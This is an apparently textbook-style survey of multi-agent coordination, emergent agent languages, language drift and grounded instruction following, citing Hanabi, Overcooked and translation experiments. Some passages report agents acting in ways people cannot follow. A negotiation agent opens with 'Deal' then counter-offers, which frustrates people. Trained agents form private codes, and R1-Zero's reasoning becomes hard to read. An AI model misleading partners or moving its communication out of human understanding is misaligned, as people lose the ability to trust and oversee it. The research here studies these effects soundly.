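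This weakness had gone unnoticed in Go and chess because an opponent's mistake can only help you there. Carroll and colleagues show the difference with two small games. In the competitive one, the agent plans for a payoff of 3, but the opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent aims for 8 and counts on its partner to choose the best move, but the partner chooses another and both get 1.

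### Strangers at a card table

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that has become the standard test of these problems. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see each other's hands but not their own. Together they try to build five colour piles in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight tokens on a hint that points out every card of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The game ends after three misplayed cards.

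Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so players use them to convey more than their literal content. Many experienced players use a colour hint to mean "play this" and a rank hint to mean "keep this", or the other way round. People can also do well without agreeing on a full set of conventions, according to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019).

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random starts for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

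Zero-shot coordination means getting separately trained agents to work together at their first meeting. Researchers usually measure it by cross-play, which pairs agents from different training runs of the same method. Success in cross-play is a minimum requirement, and the next experiments show that it is weaker evidence than it seems that agents can work with people.

### Training for partners not yet met

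Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to avoid codes that depend on arbitrary labels. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, which always works with their training partner, but two strangers who do this match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

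Other-Play gets an agent to find this choice by scrambling the labels between partners in training. Its objective is to maximise the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ in Φ

where J is the team's expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the ways to reorder the colours. If "fifth colour" reaches the partner as some other colour in every game, no agent can use it to mean "discard your first card". Cross-play rose from 2.52 to 15.32. With an extra training task, predicting which of its own cards an agent could play, it reached 22.07.

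Hu and colleagues then invited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, to play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play pairs lost all three lives in 45% of games, and the self-play pairs in 85%. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with copies of itself from other training runs, more than twice its average with people.

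Other-Play requires a designer to supply the list of relabellings, and it doesn't rule out every arbitrary code. A code such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" survives the scrambling because it doesn't matter which colour the partner sees, and at least one of the trained agents used this code. Other-Play also doesn't take into account what labels mean to people. In Say-Select, the rules don't connect the number 3 with ball 3, so Other-Play doesn't favour the obvious code over the other 119.

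Off-belief learning controls how an agent interprets its partner. A game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses them 10, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5 points. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Partners who have agreed what the light means score 10, but strangers who guess at its meaning will be wrong half the time and average 0.

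An off-belief learner in Bob's place interprets the light as if a partner acting at random had set it. The light then gives no information, so a guess is worth 0 on average and Bob does better to decline. Alice learns that signalling earns 0.5, ending the game earns 1, and removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the wall. Every training run reaches the same strategy, so agents trained separately reliably score 5 points together.

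In Hanabi, even a random partner's hint carries information, since the rules guarantee that a card hinted as red is red. A first-level agent therefore mostly plays cards that the facts make safe. A second-level agent assumes that its partner is a first-level player and infers a bit more from why such a player would have given the hint. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes how conventions build up from the literal content of the hints, one level at a time. Codes such as "red means play the second card" do not arise this way, because they have no basis in that literal content.

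However, off-belief learning makes a message channel useless when the messages have no effect of their own. Ma and colleagues tested this with a game in which one player shows a card from its own hand to tell the other which card to pick. Like the light, the shown card has no effect of its own. Off-belief agents scored 0.27 to 0.29, no better than random guessing (0.28). This remedy suits signals that carry some guaranteed truth, unlike a robot's invented messages.

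Ma and colleagues tried a different network design for the same game. It receives a description of each possible action, so the agent can compare the card it might show with the card it wants picked. The trained agents split into two groups, one that matched similar cards, as people do, and one that matched the least similar cards. Ten students then played the game, and agents from the first group picked the right card from the students' hints 77% of the time, compared with 75% when the students played with one another. But the researchers had to choose that group themselves. In a version with plain numbers, the human-like group scored 0.92 and the other group 0.93, so the reward did not favor the code that people use.

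The last remedy is practice with many different partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) describes an agent trained with a collection of self-play agents and saved copies of them from earlier in training, which stand in for less skilled players. In Overcooked, people scored more with this agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model that imitates human play, and they also preferred it.

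The agent can only learn to deal with the kinds of partner in the collection, though. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and puts only tomatoes in the pot. The agent adds onions anyway and makes worthless soup. One fix, used in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), is to give each simulated partner random extra rewards so that some have odd preferences. Another is to search for partners with different conventions. In a test with 25 people, an agent trained that way was the only one of four to beat the average that people reached with an expert human partner in the ring-shaped kitchen (*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023)). Even so, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) judge in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that variety among partners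 often fails to produce reliable results with new ones.

### Putting the convention into words

None of these methods lets a person tell the agent which convention to use. Hu and Sadigh's method, instructRL, lets a person do this before training, using a language model to relay the instruction to the agent.

One version builds on Q-learning, in which the agent normally picks the action with the highest Q-value (estimated future reward). InstructRL adds a second term, so that the agent picks the action a with the highest value of

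Q(o, a) + λ log p(a | o, instruction)

Here o is what the agent has observed, p is the probability a language model assigns to action a given the instruction and a description of o, and λ sets how much weight the language model gets.

Say-Select shows how the two terms combine. Bob's instruction is "I should select the same number as my partner", and λ is 0.25. Suppose Alice says 3, and the language model assigns a probability of 0.75 to ball 3 and 0.05 to each of the other balls and to quitting (invented figures). The added term is then 0.25 × log 0.75 = −0.07 for ball 3 and −0.75 for every other action. Early in training, all the Q-values are about zero, so the added term determines Bob's choice and he takes ball 3. Alice learns that saying 3 gets ball 3, and the two settle on the obvious code, in which each number refers to the ball with that number.

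Later, Alice repeats 3 because no good balls are left. The language model is given only her latest number, so it still favours ball 3. But Bob has learned that taking a ball after a repeat loses a point. Ball 3 scores −1 − 0.07 = −1.07 and quitting scores 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, so he quits. The instruction decides between codes that earn the same reward, but a large enough difference in reward overrides it. In all ten training runs, Alice and Bob arrived at the obvious code.

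For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions. One was to play cards that the agent's partner had pointed out by colour, and to give colour hints in return. The other was the same, but for rank. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether to play the card in position B after a given hint. They stored the answers and used them throughout training. Both agents followed their instructions, and they played about as well with copies of themselves as an agent trained without one.

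Ten people then played three games each, in random order. They played with the agent trained without instructions, with one instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction.

| Partner | Average score (standard error) | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 9.80 (3.35) | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 (3.23) | 6 of 10 |
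| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 (2.18) | 1 of 10 |

The people did better because they knew the convention. Training the agent to follow an instruction did not help partners who hadn't read it. Under Hu and Sadigh's rules a lost game scores zero, which accounts for nearly the whole gap in scores. Among finished games, the averages are 19.6, 19.5 and 20.8. One sentence about what hints meant prevented most of the losses but made little difference to the scores of finished games.

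Ten games per condition is a small sample, and the standard errors are large. The test also had no condition in which players were told about the plain agent's habits, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on instructRL and how much would come from describing any agent's habits to its partner. Hu and Sadigh would answer that a policy is easier to work with if a sentence can sum it up, and that the plain agent would be harder to describe because it used colour and rank hints interchangeably.

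The larger limitation is that the instruction is fixed before training starts, so each new instruction requires another 250,000 training batches of 128 games. Hu and Sadigh tried a shortcut, adding the language model's term to an agent that had already finished training. Its scores with partners that followed the same instruction rose by less than 0.2 points, and its scores with itself fell. The only messages the agent receives during a game are hints, and its policy has no input for a sentence such as "let's switch to rank hints."

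### Where zero-shot coordination stands in 2026

Language models can fail to find a shared convention without training, even though they have read a great deal about how people coordinate. Hayler and colleagues tested them on the cat-and-dog game and eight other small games, and two of the models failed often in seven of the nine. In one game with the light, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, decided that "on" should mean cat, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself made things worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time without this information and about 5% of the time with it, because it relied on a shared convention that didn't exist. Two much smaller models found the safe solution.

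*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) got much better results from newer models by changing the task. Each model had two hours to write a program that plays the game, test it against itself and revise it. The goal was a program that would play well with one written by someone else. The program then played without further help from the model.

In a new version of Overcooked, some kitchens require the cooks to settle on a convention while they play. In one of these, self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with separately trained ones, and Other-Play agents scored 121 and −3. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. They signalled a convention and changed it if the partner did something else. GPT-6 Astra's programs also beat all the older methods. That model couldn't name any of the six kitchens when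 asked, so it had probably not memorised solutions. However, the models were trained on much of the same text, which may give their programs some shared expectations.

Chirra and colleagues also gave some models a written guide to the Hanabi conventions of a group of human players. They tested all the agents with bots trained on records of human games and with a bot that follows those conventions.

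| Agent | Same method, another run | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows the written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network trained to lean towards GPT-6 Astra's program, with guide | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

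Agents trained with off-belief learning play nearly perfectly with each other and very badly with a partner whose conventions are new to them. A written guide makes up most of that difference. The network in the last row combines self-play with a penalty for departing from the program's choices, much as instructRL combines reward with a language model's output. It performs best with all three kinds of partner.

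The partners in these tests were bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. The guide is also used only before the game. Once the program is written, it runs without the language model, so a partner who wants to change the convention during the game can only start playing differently and hope the program adjusts.

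## Invented codes and the drift away from human language

An emergent language is a code that agents invent to earn reward. The code for the prisoners' switch had only two signals. From about 2016, researchers gave agents photographs to talk about and up to 100 symbols, hoping the symbols would come to work like words. The word "dog" refers to dogs whatever else is in the picture, and people can combine it with "brown" without agreeing on a new meaning. The invented symbols mostly did neither. Other researchers started with agents that already used English and found that training them for reward made their English worse.

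### The referential game

In a referential game, one agent has to get another to pick out the right object. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, played it with photographs. A round goes like this:

1. The program draws two of 463 everyday concepts, such as cat and apple, takes a photograph of each, and marks one as the target.
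2. The sender sees both photographs and knows which is the target.
3. The sender picks one symbol from a list of 10 or 100.
4. The receiver sees the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and chooses one.
5. Both agents earn 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The two networks share no parameters, and the symbols they exchange mean nothing at first. After training, every pair of networks succeeded in 99% or 100% of test games. One sender design did this with only two symbols, even when it had 100 to choose from.

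To see whether the symbols matched human categories, the researchers grouped objects by the symbol the sender used most for each. They then measured the percentage of objects that belonged to the most common category in their group, using 20 categories such as animals and vehicles. Perfect category names would score 100%. The two-symbol senders scored about 20%, close to the roughly 19% expected by chance, and the best of the others scored 46%.

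The sender only has to tell one picture from one other, so two symbols can be enough. In their survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) suggest that comparing brightness might work. If one symbol means "the brighter picture" and the other "the darker picture", the same picture of a dog gets the first symbol next to a lump of coal and the second next to a snowdrift. The two agents win every round without a symbol that means "dog".

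### Agents that can talk about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained agents on the same game and then replaced the photographs with random numbers. The agents scored 95% on this noise, compared with 100% on photographs and 50% for guessing. Since noise contains no dogs or apples, their code can't have depended on recognising such things.

The agents' internal representations had changed too. On a scale where 1 means identical, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 before the sender's network processed them and −0.27 afterwards. The similarity between a picture of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The sender's and receiver's similarity scores closely matched each other, but not those of the image-recognition network that supplied their input.

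Lazaridou and colleagues tried to encourage more general meanings by showing the two agents different photographs of the same concepts, so the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated this version, only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, compared with 96 of 100 for the original game. The best agents scored 83% on new pairs of this kind and 87% on noise. The 83% score does mean that their symbols carried something that two photographs of one concept tend to share, though this could be as simple as a typical colour.

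Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, and the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. They take this as evidence that symbols express comparisons. The evidence is weak, because a sender that had a name for each pattern would also change its symbol when the target changed. Keeping the target and replacing the other pattern would be a better test.

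### Codes that do not come apart into words

Human language is compositional, so the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts. Anyone who knows "red" and "square" understands "red square" without having seen one. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether agents would invent a compositional code.

The agents' world has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. An answerer sees one object. A questioner can't see it but has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. They talk for two rounds, and each sends one symbol per round. In every version of the experiment, the agents learned to do this perfectly for the objects they trained with, so the researchers tested them on combinations they hadn't seen.

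| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first exchange | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer could send 64 × 64 = 4,096 different pairs of replies, far more than it needed for 64 objects. It mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs, like entries in a codebook, so a new object had no entry.

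The questioner used its first symbol to tell the answerer which two attributes it needed. Each request had only 16 possible answers, but with 12 symbols the answerer could send 144 different pairs of replies. It assigned pairs to answers arbitrarily, so the second reply meant nothing without the first.

Four symbols allow exactly 16 pairs of replies for the 16 answers. The answerer also couldn't tell the first exchange from the second, so a reply had to mean the same thing in both. Under these limits, the agents used one symbol per attribute and one per value. For a red square, the questioner sent Y (shape?) and got 2 (square), then sent X (colour?) and got 4 (red).

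The experimenters got this code by removing every alternative, which they could do because they knew how many attributes and values the world had. A designer of household robots doesn't know those numbers. People would also have to learn the symbols, as with the prisoners' switch.

Some invented codes have more structure, even without such strict limits. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents whose message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, in which the first symbol stood for food and the second for baked food. But they also describe an experiment in which the most frequent meanings got the longest messages, whereas common words in human languages, such as "the", tend to be short. Longer messages are easier to tell apart, and the network was not penalized for extra symbols, whereas speaking takes people effort.

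In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) encouraged short messages by reducing agents' reward the longer they took. The agents had to name six shapes, each in red or blue, using six letters. A red T-shape became "eee" or "ee" and a blue one "aaa" or "aa", and each letter for red had a counterpart for blue. Bhardwaj suspects that the agents were still shortening their words when training stopped.

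These results all arise because agents are rewarded for any code that is good enough for the task. Lazaridou and Baroni call it "wishful thinking" to expect other human-like properties. Even if agents had a symbol for every kind of object, reward would not push them to match human words, because equally good codes earn the same reward, as Say-Select showed.

### Negotiators that started with English

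The obvious way to keep agents using human language is to teach them English first. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 typed negotiations in which two people divided up a few books, hats and balls. Each person had their own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points per person. If they didn't agree, both scored 0.

A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then trained it further with rewards while it bargained with a frozen copy of the imitation network. They froze the partner because the agents' messages drifted away from human language when both kept learning. They also made one update from the human conversations after every four updates from reward.

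Some agents also planned each message by drafting ten replies, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sending the reply with the best average outcome.

| Agent | Agent's score and partner's, against the imitation network | Agent's score and partner's, against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
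| Imitation, then reward | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation, then reward, with planning | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

Training by reward raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the frozen partner it had practised with, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The planning agent outscored the people it played, but its own average was no better than the imitation network's. The people scored less because they often preferred no deal to giving in, whereas the frozen partner gave in much more readily.

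The precautions kept the English fluent, but the planning agent did not always use phrases with their usual meaning. It often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, these phrases usually came at the end, and the other person rarely went on bargaining. Lewis and colleagues think the agent had learned that opening this way made its offers more likely to succeed.

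### Three kinds of drift

Language drift happens when an agent's words move away from their human meaning while it trains for task reward. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish drift in grammar, in word meaning and in the use of sentences in context.

Structural drift damages the grammar of an agent's language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that shortened "is it a cat?" to "is cat?". The listener could understand the question without the missing words, so the agent earned no extra reward for keeping them.

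In semantic drift, words change meaning. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. The agents came to use "punk" for "child", and one model wrote "punk" 15 times in 35 test sentences where the correct English contained "child". It translated a French sentence about a child sitting on a rock as "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", which the second agent translated into perfect German.

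Pragmatic drift is a change in what a sentence conveys in context. A 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues used a game in which a listener had to pick the target from two cartoon pictures, based on a speaker's message. In one version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target, so every message was grammatical and true. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess. The listener that had trained with the speaker picked the right one. The pair may have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, for example, or for a darker picture.

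The researchers then let reward adjust more of the agents' networks.

| Parts of the agents that reward adjusted | Success with the agent listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The part that chooses a caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| That part and the speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| That part and both agents' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As the agents adapted to each other, they did better together and slightly worse with people. An automatic check of the English would miss this because each caption was correct. It shows up only when someone compares how the agents do with a trained partner and with a human.

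### Mixing human examples into the training

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had already tried a remedy in their 2016 paper. Their sender spent half its training playing the referential game and half learning to label photographs with 100 ordinary names. The agents still succeeded fully at the game. When the target was something the sender had learned to name, it used exactly the right name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

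The names helped people even with pictures of other things. When shown the sender's word and the two pictures, people chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For a stretch of sea, the sender used the word "dolphin", and all ten people chose correctly. But the test included only pictures that the receiver agent had got right. Even for things it could name, the sender used some other symbol more than half the time.

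In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that agents did better when they learned from human examples before practising with each other (self-play) than when they did so afterwards. Agents that invent a code first might use word 5 for "square" and then learn from people that word 1 means "square". They change their use of word 1 but not word 5, so two words now mean "square" and no word has word 1's old meaning. If the agents learn word 1 from people first, they fill in the words they haven't been taught through self-play.

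Starting with an invented language was wasteful even when the researchers gave agents made-up languages with exactly the same structure as the target language. Those agents needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy.

In a harder game with photographs and English captions, training on examples only at the start wasn't enough. Alternating between examples and self-play worked much better than finishing one before starting the other. Each round of self-play usually lowered the agents' accuracy with English, and the next round of examples more than restored it. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped a little. Agents trained by alternating still did better with English than agents that learned from the examples alone.

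### Rewarding good English and true descriptions

Lee and colleagues changed the reward itself. In their translation game, the first agent's reward for an English message can include three terms:

R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(photograph | English)

The first term measures success at the task, through the probability that the second agent assigns to the correct German translation after reading the message. The second measures the probability that a language model assigns to the message as English. The third measures how well the message fits a photograph of the scene, according to a network that matches pictures with captions. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

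The researchers scored both translations by their overlap with human ones (the BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100).

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With the language-model term | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| With the language-model and photograph terms | 24.75 | 28.08 |

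Training on task reward alone more than halved the quality of the English. Adding a language-model term repaired most of the grammar, but the messages lost some of their content. In one example, the message mentioned an old man's jacket but left out that it was black until the photograph term was added. The researchers found no case of "child" turning into "punk" when all three terms were used.

This remedy improved the German as well as the English, so it did not hurt performance on the task. Lee and colleagues think the extra terms help by narrowing the search. The first agent chooses each word from a vocabulary of about 20,000, and most sequences of words are useless. The method needs a matching photograph for each training sentence, which is easy to arrange for captions but harder for an instruction like "wait until the soup is cool".

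### Letting reward choose but not write

The 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues compared several ways of combining English with reward. The method that worked best with people trained a network to write captions, froze it, and then used reward to train only a second part that chooses among 20 of its captions. The researchers measured success on hard pairs of pictures, where random guessing would score 0.5.

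| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, with an invented code | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captions only | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the captions | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Captions and reward together | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Reward chooses among captions from a frozen network | 0.83 | 0.86 |

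The frozen writer scored 15 points lower than an invented code with the training partner, but 36 points higher with people. Most of the methods that used reward to train the writing did worse with people than a speaker that had never trained for the task. Part of the gain from reward training depended on a partner that had learned the private code.

A speaker that chooses among captions is limited to the captions the frozen network generates. If none of the 20 captions mentions the difference between the two pictures, the speaker has no good choice.

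### Passing the language on

Lu and colleagues borrowed an idea from research on how human languages evolve. Linguists have found that a language becomes more regular when each generation learns it from a limited number of examples, because learners pick up general rules more easily than exceptions. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with an agent that has already learned a human language and repeats these steps:

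1. Copy the agent. The original is the student and the copy is the teacher.
2. Train the teacher for task reward for a short time, during which its language may drift.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many situations.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages, then make it the starting point for the next round.

The student trains for too short a time to memorise the teacher's oddities, so it mostly picks up the regular part of the language.

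The researchers tested seeded iterated learning in a small game where an agent describes objects with five properties, using one fixed word for each value. Agents began with about 65% accuracy in both their word use and the task. Ordinary reward training improved task success more than correct word use. Seeded iterated learning beat it on both measures, and also beat a method that kept mixing in the original examples. Lu and colleagues report the same pattern in the French, English and German game, where agents kept their language without giving up reward. The method needs no more human examples after the start, but students are likely to mistake the first agent's consistent errors for rules.

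### Teaching agents to describe what they see

The remedies described so far apply to agents whose only task is to communicate. Agents that also move around and act must learn to use a message channel while learning what to do. In LangGround, the method from *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (2024), these agents still send lists of numbers rather than words, but training moves each list closer to the numbers that a language model assigns to a description of what the agent sees.

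Toquebiau and colleagues went further and had agents send the words themselves. In one of their games, four agents hunt two prey on a grid, and each agent sees only nearby squares. A program with hand-written rules describes what each agent sees, such as prey to the north. The agents learn to produce these descriptions and to match them with scenes while learning to hunt from rewards.

In five games, these agents ended up with higher scores than agents that invented codes, including the researchers' own version of LangGround. Their messages averaged 1.19 words. Agents that learned the descriptions but could not send messages also beat silent agents that had not learned them. Learning to describe the scene evidently helped the agents identify what mattered in it, even when they could not communicate.

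Toquebiau and colleagues then built teams from agents that had trained separately. Agents with invented codes and LangGround agents, whose messages were still lists of numbers, did clearly worse in these mixed teams. The agents that used words did only moderately worse and still performed best. When the researchers typed in a message about prey in some direction, an agent generally became more likely to move that way. The effect was less clear for "west" because these agents already tended to move west.

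This approach raised the reward in every game, but the language is tiny because the rules cover only what the researchers expected to matter, such as the directions of prey. An agent can't tell a person that it is stuck, because the program never gave it an example of that message.

### Drift in language models

Large language models know far more English than any of these agents, but reward can still change how they write. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reward on problems with checkable answers. The reward depended on the final answer and the layout, but not on the wording of the reasoning, which was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

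The text here is the model's own working, so the model had no partner with whom to develop a private code. But DeepSeek's remedy counts English words without checking what they mean, so a model that wrote "punk" for "child" would still get the full score. The language-model term in the translation game has the same weakness.

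## Teaching agents to follow instructions

The meanings of words drift when an agent's only check on them is a partner whose meanings are drifting too. Researchers can avoid this by writing a program that checks whether an agent did what a sentence asked and rewards it only if it did. An agent that takes "red" to mean blue then misses rewards until it corrects itself.

An agent that follows instructions has a language-conditioned policy, the π(a | o, g) from the first section, where g is the instruction. The policy and the reward must both depend on g. Suppose a red mug and a blue mug are on a table, and a person asks for each half the time. The agent earns +1 for the right mug and −1 for the wrong one, so it averages 0 if it ignores the words and 1 if it understands them. But if the designer gives +1 for any mug, an agent that ignores the words does as well as one that understands them.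 If the reward depends on the words but the policy never receives them, the agent can only guess which mug is right.

### What the words cost

Training an agent to follow instructions with reinforcement learning requires a way to check whether it has carried out each one, so that it can be rewarded. For "put a ball next to the blue door", a program has to find the balls and the door and test whether any ball is next to the door. That is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of every object. In a real kitchen there is no such record, and a request like "tidy up a bit" would be hard to check even if there were.

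The agent also needs enough experience to cover the combinations of words. Forty shapes and thirteen colours make 520 phrases such as "purple toothbrush", and an agent that learned each phrase separately would have to practise all of them. Longer sentences make this impossible. One simple artificial language for agents, described below, allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions, which would take nearly 800,000 years to practise at a million per second.

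Finally, an agent that starts with random weights has to learn to see and move while it learns the words. In the simulated room of *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), the agent typically needed about 60 small movements to reach an object and got its reward only at the end. A penalty at that point doesn't show whether the agent misread the word, mistook the object or bumped into it by accident.

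### Linking words to the world by hand

Winograd's SHRDLU avoided all these problems because Winograd wrote the links between words and blocks himself. The program could even ask for more information. But it could not learn a new concept or action, as Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) point out in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*.

Roboticists later applied the same idea to machines with cameras and arms. Tellex and colleagues describe how this works for "Grab an apple". A parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, separates the verb from the noun phrase. Rules then turn the result into a logical formula:

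∃x (apple(x) ∧ grab(x))

Some systems translate "Grab the apple" into a logical formula such as ∃x (apple(x) ∧ grab(x)), which means that there is some x that is an apple and that the robot grabs. Programmers connect apple(x) to an object detector and grab(x) to software that plans arm movements. Systems like this can work out what "it" means in "Grab the apple, I want to eat it". But building the dictionary that links words to their logical meanings takes a lot of time, and people without training say things it doesn't cover. Ready-made parsers also fit poorly, because many of them learned from text such as newspaper articles, while people talking to robots give commands and describe where things are.

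A formula also treats "apple" as either true or false of an object, while a detector gives only a degree of confidence. Probabilistic grounding instead scores how well each phrase fits each candidate object, place or movement, and chooses the best overall match. Tellex and several co-authors published a well-known system of this kind for a robotic forklift in 2011. It learned its scores from commands paired with the actions they described.

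Suppose someone asks for "the mug on the tray" and the robot sees two candidates. The first is clearly a mug, so it scores 0.9 for "mug", but it stands beside the tray and scores only 0.2 for "on". The second is half hidden and scores 0.6 for "mug", but it sits on the tray and scores 0.8 for "on". Multiplying the scores gives 0.18 for the first and 0.48 for the second, so the robot takes the second. A rule that accepted only objects the detector was sure about would have picked the wrong mug. Learning replaces the hand-written definitions, but the grammar still determines which scores the robot multiplies.

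### Formal symbols or learned numbers

Cohen and colleagues place methods for grounding robot commands on a spectrum. At one end, a system translates a sentence into a formal language that people defined. At the other, a neural network turns the sentence and the camera image into embeddings (long lists of numbers), then maps these directly to movements.

"Go to the store on Main Street, and always avoid the parking lot" shows what the formal end offers. In temporal logic, which has symbols for "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□), it becomes

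◇ store ∧ □ ¬parking_lot

Before the robot moves, software can check whether its plan satisfies this formula. The formula also applies on any street, whereas a list of moves such as "north, north, west" would work only on one map. But a formula can contain only the symbols that designers have supplied, so the robot can't avoid puddles on request if nobody has defined "puddle".

A network that works with embeddings accepts any sentence but may not follow it. It needs more data and computing power, and its behaviour is harder to explain or guarantee. Cohen and colleagues cite an older finding that models with more built-in structure do better when data are scarce, while flexible ones can do better when data are plentiful. This helps explain why agents that learned language from scratch appeared mainly in simulators, where training data are easy to collect.

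### A room with two objects

Hermann and colleagues built one of the best-known of these agents at DeepMind. Its input was an 84 × 84 pixel image of a simulated 3D room and a text instruction. In the basic task, the room held two objects and the instruction was one of 59 words for shapes, colours, patterns, relative size or relative shade. The agent received a reward of +1 for going to the right object and −1 for going to the wrong one.

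With reward alone, the agent learned nothing in millions of episodes because the rewards were too rare to teach it to see. The researchers then added four training objectives. As it moved around, the agent predicted the next image from the current image and its own movement. It also predicted the words of the instruction from what it could see, which associates words with sights even when no reward arrives. The other two objectives were to predict rewards and to learn again from stored experience. The agent with all four learned fastest.

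Much of the early training had little to do with language. The researchers taught agents the names of 20 shapes, such as "saxophone" and "zebra". An agent that already knew two other words learned these notably faster than an untrained one, because it could already look around and walk to things. Agents that knew more words learned faster still.

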